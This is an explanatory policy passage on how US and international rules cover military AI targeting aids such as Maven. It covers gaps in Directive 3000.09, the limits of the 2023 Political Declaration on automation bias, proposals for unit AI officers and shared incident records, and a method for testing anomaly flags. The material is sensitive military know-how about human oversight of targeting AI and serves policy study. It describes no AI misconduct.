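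The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, does not fully cover decision aids. The version issued in January 2023 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and to have displays that trained operators can readily understand. But it applies to weapon systems, including the targeting functions built into them, so it fits Patriot and Aegis much better than a separate platform such as Maven, which lists targets for people to strike with other equipment. Because a person chooses each target from that list, the directive's main safeguard, human judgment, can appear to be satisfied even if the person had only 20 seconds to decide.

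The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers military AI in general, including decision aids. States that endorse it agree that people who use these systems or approve their use should have enough training to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and doesn't specify how much training is enough. It also doesn't mention the opposite error of rejecting good output. A course that taught officers to doubt AI in general would seem to meet the declaration's aim, although it could make them reject good output more often.

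Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have proposed more practical measures, including AI officers in individual units and records of incidents. An AI officer could keep track of known faults and make sure each new watch hears about them, which the Gettysburg's crew lacked. But the officer would need the authority to have an aid switched off or restricted, and a small unit might treat the post as an extra duty for someone with little time.

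Shared records can expose faults that no single crew would notice. Suppose an aid mislabels one rare type of airliner, which happens once in 2,000 labels, and each ship handles 200 labels a week. One crew would see the fault about once every ten weeks and might attribute it to chance. Forty ships together would see it about four times a week. The records would have to include how many labels the aid got right, or a reader would see only a list of failures. Crews also have to be willing to report their own mistakes, which they probably won't be if reports lead straight to discipline.

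The best-documented change in 2026 was Central Command's update of the Maven software after Minab. Central Command could test whether the new anomaly flags help by recording each flag, the officer's response and the result of a later check. If officers dismissed 200 flags and 30 of those targets turned out to be civilian buildings, they were trusting the flags too little. If they spent a day on each of 200 flags and found one real error, the engineers would have a reason to make the flags more selective, depending on how much harm that error would have caused.
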